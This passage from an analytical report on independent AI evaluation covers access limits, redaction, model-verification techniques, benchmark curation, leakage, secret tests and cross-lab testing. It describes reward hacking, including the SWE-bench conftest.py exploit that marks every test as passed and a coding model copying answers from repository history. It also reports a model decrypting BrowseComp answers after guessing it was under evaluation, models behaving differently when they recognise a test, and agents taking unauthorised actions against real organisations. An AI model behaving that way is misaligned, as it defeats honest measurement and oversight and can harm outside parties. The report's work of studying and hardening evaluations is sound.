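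Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

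By early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the systems can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could disclose this because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Without that right, a report that found no misbehaviour could seem reassuring even if the team had been unable to look in the right places. SciUnit prevents a similar misreading by marking "N/A" when a circuit model cannot take a test.

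### When readers cannot see the evidence

A review that METR published in October shows how much a reader of a company's internal report can miss. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its systems posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They used only the company's internal report, before the staff-like access began. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the systems' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

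The internal report contained examples, omitted from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and unable to discover the mistake. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the reviewers could share their conclusion. But readers still cannot check whether the examples are as worrying as the reviewers thought.

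METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 METR received test scores for unreleased systems, measurements from training and time with researchers. It did not try the unreleased systems itself, so its assessment was closer to an audit of Anthropic's records than to a test by a second laboratory.

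Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders cannot judge how much that evidence should narrow the range.

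The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also gave different impressions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but concealed how close it was to 2. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July systems was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

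Anthropic redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Secrecy interfered less earlier in the year, when METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. That report concerned the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies, which is less commercially sensitive than the speed of their research.

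Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety practices that work, outside scientists could contribute, and everyone could see which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly to the companies. The argument is strong for methods of monitoring and alignment training, but weaker for details that would speed up every developer's research, because spreading those could increase the risk. Cotra also concedes some limits. A METR investigation she worked on described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code, so readers could assess the reasoning but not rerun the analysis.

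A judgment based on redacted evidence is much like the BioModels entries that Smith and colleagues call "historically reproduced". Someone competent once checked it, but others lack what they need to check it again. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, makes a related point in EconoTimes' report on the METR team, that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Ways to prove which system answered

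Technical methods can replace some of the trust that proprietary systems require. The simplest is a *frozen snapshot*, a dated version that the developer promises to serve unchanged. Developers already sell dated versions of large systems, and the main cost is keeping computers available for a version that few customers want. But a snapshot may freeze only the trained AI. To make a test repeatable, the developer must also freeze the hidden instructions and filters, and outsiders still have to trust that it has done so.

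A *signed log* makes it harder to alter test records later. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character in the file changes. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the weights before the test. For every request, it then signs a record of the question, the answer, the time and the fingerprint of the previous record. If anyone later removes or edits a record, the chain of fingerprints no longer matches, so a developer who logs five runs of a test cannot delete the four worst unnoticed. Logging requires few resources, and web browsers rely on similar public logs to detect fraudulent security certificates. But the log cannot prove that the weights with the published fingerprint produced the answers.

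Testers can look for a substituted system themselves by comparing statistics. Suppose a laboratory asks a system to name a fruit 1,000 times in January and 1,000 times in June:

| | Apple | Mango | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 620 | 250 | 130 |
| June | 560 | 300 | 140 |

If nothing had changed, the best estimates for each month would be the averages: 590, 275 and 135. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts *O* and these expected counts *E*:

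$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E} = 2\left(\frac{30^2}{590} + \frac{25^2}{275} + \frac{5^2}{135}\right) \approx 8.0$$

Chance alone would give a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so something has probably changed. The test does not show what changed, which could be new weights, a new hidden instruction or different rounding. A pass is also weak evidence, since two versions could name fruit equally often but differ on requests for weapons. A dishonest provider could recognise the test's requests and send them to the genuine system.

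In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a more sensitive test of this kind on companies that serve Meta's Llama systems. They used the weights Meta had published as a reference and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from the reference answers. With a proprietary system, outsiders can compare the answers only with earlier answers from the same developer. They may detect a change, but they cannot confirm that the version they first tested was the one the developer named.

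*Attestation* provides a reference by relying on special hardware. The developer runs the AI in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine. The process has four steps:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads, and that software calculates a fingerprint of the weights.
2. The tester sends a random number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old certificate.
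3. The chip signs both fingerprints and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The tester checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

Remote attestation proves that a particular program and set of weights ran on a genuine chip, provided that the chip's key has stayed secret. Someone trustworthy must also have read the program, because attestation identifies the software but doesn't show what it does. An enclave can hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer.

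Apple has used attestation commercially since 2024. Its phones send certain AI requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. Safety testing is harder because the developer being checked usually owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, including, in some cases, the keys used for attestation. Placing the machine in a third party's building would reduce this risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, secure enclaves also still need all parties to be online at the same time, and such tools must become more efficient before people can use them reliably at scale.

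A *zero-knowledge proof* does not depend on trusting a chip. It uses mathematics to show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. This is practical only because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of an AI's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

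The checker picks a random list of numbers, say (1, 1), and multiplies each side by it. On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 1) into (11, 15), and the first turns that into (41, 93). The right side gives (41, 94), which doesn't match, so the claim is false. The last entry of the claimed product should be 50. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million. A wrong answer could pass by luck, but the checker can make that extremely unlikely by choosing from a large range of numbers. Proof systems build on checks like this and add encryption, so the checker never sees the matrices.

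Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for one run of an AI with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. This was impressive for the method, but an evaluation with 500 agent tasks and 50 calls to the AI in each would need 25,000 proofs, which would take about 260 days at that speed. The leading proprietary systems are probably much larger. Proof systems also use whole-number arithmetic, so the AI in the proof may round differently from the version customers use.

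Testers could reduce the cost by combining a signed log with spot checks. The developer would first sign all 25,000 answers and then have to prove 300 that the tester picks at random. If it had substituted another system for 1% of the calls, the chance of catching at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

At 15 minutes per proof, this would take about three days instead of 260 days. The order matters because a developer that knew in advance which answers it had to prove could use the genuine system only for those.

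## How AI tests are reviewed, and what happens when they must stay secret

A test can be faulty even when there is proof of which AI system took it. An answer key can be wrong, a scoring program can have a bug, and a task can be impossible with the tools provided. Brain-model collections rely on curators and automatic tests to catch such faults. Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluations for the Inspect harness, started out much the same way but stopped most of its curation in May 2026.

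### How Inspect Evals checks a contribution

The UK AI Security Institute started the library in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The AI Security Institute said that many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), by Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, describes lessons from eight months of maintaining the library, which by then held more than 70 evaluations.

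Volunteers converted evaluations from published papers, in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Their work went through these checks:

1. The contributor wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, method and scoring, and how to verify it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan.
2. The contributor wrote the code, with automatic tests for any custom tools and scoring.
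3. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's versions on part of the data.
4. Someone read the logs to confirm that a leading AI system or a human could complete the tasks, and to look for reward hacking.
5. The contributor ran a leading AI system and compared its score with the published one. Someone had to investigate any difference of more than 5%.

The last check resembles the BioModels curators' attempts to reproduce a published figure. Mismatches were common because papers often omitted settings such as the temperature.

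This check was less reliable when a full run was too expensive, because contributors then used a random sample that cost up to $100 or covered 10–20% of the items. If the published score is 50% and the sample has 100 questions, a perfect copy of the evaluation will fall outside a 5-point limit by chance more than a quarter of the time. A faulty copy that lowers the true score to 42% will pass about 30% of the time.

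Later, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* also required an analysis of transcripts from each AI system tested and a report on whether the evaluation's name matched what it measured. Contributors could have AI agents draft both, but a human maintainer had to approve the code.

By 2026 the library had more than 120 evaluations, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains why the maintainers could not continue this way. Stable results require fixed versions of supporting software, but evaluations in the same package needed conflicting versions. Thorough checks also discouraged contributors. Since May 8, authors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories, and the library lists each one with a link to an exact version of its code.

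Inspect Evals now automatically checks that this version exists and that the entry is not a duplicate. An AI reviewer then reads the code to see whether the task looks runnable, matches its description and contains nothing malicious, though maintainers can overrule its objections. The guidelines on validity and scoring are no longer mandatory, and none of the entry checks compares scores with a published result. A new listing therefore guarantees less than a ModelDB entry, whose curators at least run the program.

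The older evaluations remain available. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the nonprofit that now maintains the library accepts code only from pre-approved contributors, but anyone can report a fault and upload logs that show it. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in one implementation can spread to everyone who uses it, so faults matter more in a shared library.

### What audits have found

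AI conferences review evaluations too. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021 and has required authors to submit their data and code with the paper since 2025. That lets referees inspect an evaluation, but they rarely have time to check every answer or test whether the scoring can be cheated.

Auditors who did have time found many mistakes. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from the multiple-choice evaluation MMLU. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. In 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench. Some customers in those tasks ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged.

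In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive audit of agent evaluations so far. They built BenchJack, an AI agent that reads an evaluation's code, looks for ways to get points without doing the tasks, and writes a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular evaluations, and on nine of them its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

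The exploit for the coding evaluation SWE-bench takes nine lines of code. The harness applies the AI's changes and then runs the software's tests on the same isolated computer. The testing program automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`, and the harness does not remove one that the AI has added, so the AI can use this file to change every test result to "passed".

SWE-bench and WebArena had already passed peer review at ICLR, another leading conference. WebArena tests web browsing, and BenchJack found that the agent being tested could access the correct answers.

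An exploit shows that cheating is possible, although it doesn't show that earlier high scores came from cheating. But Wang and colleagues also describe a coding AI, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the software's own history. Its developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Excluding the copied answers, it would have scored about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

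BenchJack then alternated between attacking an evaluation and repairing it. On four evaluations with sound basic designs, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. For WebArena and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, three rounds of repairs stopped every exploit it tried. These results are encouraging, but an attacker that learns new methods may find flaws that BenchJack missed.

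### Why a public test wears out

Anyone can audit a public evaluation this way, and it is also easier to reproduce. But publishing a test can ruin it, though this did not happen to the Potjans–Diesmann circuit. Engineers spent years publicly tuning simulators to that circuit, but a fast simulator still had to pass a separate correctness check, so at worst the result was a simulator that was fast on this circuit and slow on others.

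An AI evaluation usually produces only a score. If the questions enter the training data, the score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. An AI that can solve half of all questions, and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them, will score 60%, because it gets the memorised 20% and half of the remaining 80%. Developers can get a similar effect by training on many questions like those in the test, without copying any.

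A leak can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. Leaked answers to a hacking test make it look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. Leaked prompts from a refusal test are worse, because a developer can train the system to refuse those prompts while it still complies with others.

Some AI tests are also dangerous to publish, unlike a circuit model of the sensory cortex. A test of whether an AI can help make a biological weapon may need detailed questions with correct answers, and these would be useful to someone trying to make such a weapon.

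### Measuring leakage

The cleanest way to measure leakage is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then compare scores on the two sets. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some AI systems scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many leading systems scored about the same on both.

A much larger gap appeared in 2026 in tests of hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the technology company noze, reports that OpenAI's system scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a newer version that uses software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Leakage could explain part of this 61-point gap, but the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. Testing an older system, trained before either set became public, would help separate these two effects. If that system also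 did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

The evidence is more direct for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench selected by human reviewers. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI found flawed tests in more than half of the tasks it sampled. OpenAI also found that leading AI systems could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. This proves that the systems had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the evaluation in February 2026.

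### Measuring whether AI systems recognise a test

Keeping the questions secret does not stop an AI system from noticing that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 AI systems could do this. They showed each system 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test.

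Each system's score is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 systems scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest system scored highest.

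The transcripts' writing style affected these judgments. Every system judged transcripts of Claude at work more natural than those of GPT or Gemini, so a careless choice of transcripts could change the ranking. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They also asked the systems directly, so the experiment measures whether the systems can recognise a test, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or behave differently as a result.

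Other work suggests that some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing an AI's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The two systems' figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the problem has shrunk. An AI may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

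*The Evaluation Differential* highlights an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained AI systems not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). Covert behaviour fell, but the systems' awareness of being tested rose, so they may have behaved better partly because they knew they were being tested. The paper concludes that when a system behaves differently in tests and in use, testers should restrict their safety claims to the conditions they tested. That seems right, although it means a company can say much less about how its product will behave after release.

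An AI system that recognizes a test can also use that knowledge to find the answers. BrowseComp asks AI systems to find obscure facts on the web, and its answers are published in encrypted form. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, after many unsuccessful searches, guessed that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, found the decryption method online and decrypted the answers.

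### AILuminate's practice and official tests

A common remedy for leakage is to publish practice questions and keep the real ones hidden. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association known for tests of computing speed, does this on a large scale with AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

Three suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and an official set. Each set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, while others include a simple excuse, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. MLCommons published 10% of the practice set and gives developers the rest on request. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official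 set.

Several AI systems judge each response together, and people check a small sample. MLCommons also keeps secret which systems it uses and how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without making the chatbot safe in general.

The grade depends on the percentage of unsafe responses. Except at the top, MLCommons compares this with a reference score. To set the reference, it takes the two best-scoring small systems with relatively open weights and uses the worse of their two scores. If the reference were 2%, the grades would work out as follows:

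| Grade | Rule | Unsafe responses out of 12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 121–359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 720 or more |

The reference should improve as small systems do, so a chatbot that stays the same may get a lower grade later. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many safe ones. They also wrongly flag the reference's safe responses, so the errors partly cancel out in most grades, but not in "Excellent", which has an absolute limit. If the judges wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, a perfectly safe chatbot would get 24 failures, twice the number allowed.

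Because the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, comparing a chatbot's results on them can reveal memorisation. If a chatbot gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the practice prompts and 1.2% of the official ones, the gap would be about eight times its standard error, too large to be chance. But training a chatbot on the suppliers' general style would improve both scores equally, so the comparison would not detect it. MLCommons's rules therefore also allow it to exclude or ban developers who tune a system to the test without making it safer, and forbid developers from advertising a grade for a system whose instructions or filters have changed since the test.

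Version 1.1 of the AILuminate benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each of English and French, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains that companies can use practice results internally but may publish only official results under the MLCommons name. MLCommons is also developing tests of agents and of systems that handle images, according to its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

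AILuminate's main test doesn't include expert attackers or long conversations, so a good grade covers less than a buyer might assume. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading systems earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but that every system tested became less safe when testers used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safeguards.

### Rotation, marker strings and trusted testers

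The developer of a proprietary system could record the hidden questions during an official test, but testers have several ways to limit the damage.

Testers can rotate the questions, as the newer ExploitBench does by using only recent vulnerabilities, but scores from different years are then no longer comparable. To link the scores, testers can keep some questions in both versions or run an old AI system on the new set. The second method fails if the developer has retired the old system.

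They can also put a *marker string* (often called a canary string), a long random code, in every file of the evaluation. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If an AI can later complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on the files. This method takes almost no effort, but it only works if developers cooperate and nobody copies the questions without the code.

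A trusted organisation can run the test so that nobody else sees the questions. Abbas and colleagues found that owners of private test sets each had their own access rules, which made it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on them. They called for one trusted system that everyone could use. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a step towards this, in which Google tested a Gemini Flash Lite system with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. A secure enclave hid the weights from the testers and the prompts from Google, but it ran in Google's own cloud, so the testers still had to trust Google.

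None of these methods prevents AI systems from recognising tests, since a question nobody has seen before can still look like an exam question. Testers could make their tasks more like ordinary use and measure whether AI systems recognise them less often. EvalDetectBench accepts any evaluation written for Inspect, so a library could use it to list how easily AI systems recognise each test.

### Errors in a secret test

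Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test hacking ability. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

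The institute also disclosed that a set-up error had given the systems more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start and adds that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the systems' safeguards were off but doesn't mention the error.

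Twelve successes in 12 runs statistically suggest a true success rate of at least 78%. But an error that affects every run could make the result repeatable and still wrong about whether the systems could break in from the intended starting point.

A reviewer with the logs could check whether the successful attacks used the extra access, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol had it too. If it did, the error alone would not explain why the newer systems succeeded and the older one failed. The most convincing check would be to correct the error and repeat some of the runs. Any competent laboratory could do this if the test were public, but when it is secret, readers depend on the institute and whomever it admits.

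Errors in closed tests can also harm people outside them. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 that the institute ran 122 times with access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that a mistake in the isolation settings gave AI systems internet access during tests at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking ability. Reviewers of secret tests should therefore check how the AI systems are contained, as well as the questions and scoring.

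### What testers can publish about a secret test

Readers can judge a secret test fairly well without seeing its questions if the testers describe it properly. The AAIMES Network is the international network of AI testing institutes. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, recommends being as transparent as possible by default and distinguishes three audiences. The table applies this advice to a secret hacking test.

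| Audience | What testers can share |
| --- | --- |
| The public | The test's purpose, the scoring method, the exact AI system and settings, the uncertainty, known limitations and conflicts of interest; how the testers wrote and validated the tasks, perhaps with harmless invented examples |
| Trusted institutions, such as government testers | The tasks and answers, and methods of attack, under suitable controls |
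| The developer of the tested system | Detailed findings about its weaknesses, so that it can fix them |

The guidance gives the example of a system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another system with 87 correct answers is not clearly better. Readers can't judge this uncertainty from a percentage unless they also know the number of questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margin of error on the 91.5% figure would be about 4 points with 200 requests and just over 1 point with 2,000.

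Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives counts, which are more useful. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's own hacking suite, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Readers can calculate that the gap is far too large to be chance. But they can't tell from the counts whether the challenges are sound, so the public also needs to know how the testers validated the challenges and whether anyone independent checked them.

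Testers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test files before the first run, a safeguard the guidance does not mention. If they release the files years later, or show them to a reviewer, anyone who sees them can confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

The guidance also recommends that testers hold back some questions even from tests that are safe to publish. Holding back a small share may not be enough, according to the guidance, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material. Testers have not settled how much to hold back.

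### How much to keep secret

The best argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws because they could read the code, and Gema and colleagues could recheck MMLU's answers because anyone can download them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that detailed public records can reveal when a test is no longer useful. By 2023, for example, RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive language, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, yet many researchers went on using it after 2024. The paper proposes keeping a public history of how people have used each question, along with any reports of suspected leaks.

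The argument for secrecy is that testers can release a secret question later, but can't remove a published one from every copy of the internet that developers have saved. Flaws in a secret test may stay hidden for longer, but a few competent reviewers can find many of the flaws that the public would. The disagreement is therefore partly about how good those reviewers are and whether they can speak freely.

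Testers can publish some parts of a test and keep others secret. The flaw in SWE-bench was in the software that ran and scored the tasks, and outsiders could find a similar flaw in a secret test if that software were public. Testers can publish questions about ordinary software once they have replaced them, which lets outsiders check old scores. Publishing the scoring method is riskier when AI judges do the scoring, because of the filter problem that worries MLCommons.

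Some questions are unsafe to publish even after a test is retired, because a correct answer about, for example, how to make a pathogen more infectious is still dangerous. Reviewers with clearance may be the only outside check these questions ever get, so it matters a great deal who chooses the reviewers and whether they also work for the developer whose system is being tested.

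## Testing across AI developers so far, and who runs it

Two AI companies can publish scores on the same evaluation without running the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks. For several releases OpenAI reported scores on 477 of them, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later systems. A system that passes 70% of 477 tasks has solved about 334. Its score on the full set could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

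That ambiguity disappears if one tester runs every company's system the same way. Rival companies, government institutes and a security startup have all tried some version of this.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's systems

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their systems' safeguards so that filters would not interrupt the tests. They wanted to learn what kinds of bad behaviour the systems might attempt, and did not try to estimate how often that behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

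OpenAI (2025) published its half as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, with results for both companies' systems:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping a secret that the AI's instructions contain | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 had perfect scores on passwords; on harder secret phrases, Claude matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude |
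| Answering hard factual questions without web access | Claude refused as many as 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but gave more false answers |
| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning turned on than off |

In Anthropic's half of the joint tests, o3 behaved most robustly. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse than o3 did, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

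OpenAI warned that the comparison was not exact, and one test in its report shows why. The test used conversations that push an AI to disobey its standing instructions. Human testers had found these conversations by attacking particular OpenAI systems, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI expected. If attackers spend a month on system A and keep the 100 prompts that work, and 40 of them also work on system B, then B looks much safer than A, but nobody has spent a month looking for B's weaknesses. A fair test would give the attackers equal time with both.

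OpenAI also left out tests that depend on a separate message from the software developer, because the two companies structure these messages differently. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

Each company used its own internal tests, so the exercise compared AI systems rather than laboratories, and neither company's results could reveal a fault in the other's grader. The companies did agree on one broad conclusion, since Anthropic's tests also found OpenAI's reasoning systems robust. Outsiders could read examples but couldn't rerun the tests under the same conditions. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine article.

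PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* quotes Anthropic as saying it hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices". OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard scaffolding for future rounds, which it thought independent and government testers could help provide. In early 2026, by contrast, an outside evaluator, METR, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

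### Joint exercises by government institutes

Government institutes had already tried joint testing. In November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes led a pilot for the new international network, which now has ten members. The participants tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made false statements about a text it had been given. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Because Meta had published the weights, they could all be sure they were testing the same AI.

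A second exercise, in February 2025, covered two public-weight AIs in ten languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore's institute led the work, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, violence, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both an AI judge and human annotators scored the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied between languages. A judge that is less reliable in one language can hide weak safeguards there. If an AI gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, but the judge catches 95% of them in English and 60% in Telugu, the reported rates will be 9.5% and 6%, and the AI will appear safer in Telugu.

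The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the hacking tests. The institutes tested both open-weight and proprietary systems on tasks from public evaluations. They focused on problems of method rather than scores, which was sensible for a pilot, but readers can learn little from the exercise about which systems were safer.

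These lessons fed into *Best Practice*, a guide for independent testers that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It covers existing automated evaluations, mostly of what an AI can do. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how an AI is inclined to behave, or studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications. A shared safety suite would need the most guidance in these areas. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next give particular attention to agents.

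The guide advises testers who adjust prompts or settings to get the best from an AI to use separate tasks for tuning and for the reported score, which complicates comparisons between laboratories. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that might leave 50 for the final score. If the AI passes half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for all 200. A shared suite therefore has to be large, or its managers must supply separate practice tasks. Laboratories would also have to agree on which tasks to use for tuning, because otherwise one could tune on tasks that another uses for its final score.

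### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker lists 17 evaluations and 78 reports on individual AI systems. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish the results, but keep the questions private.

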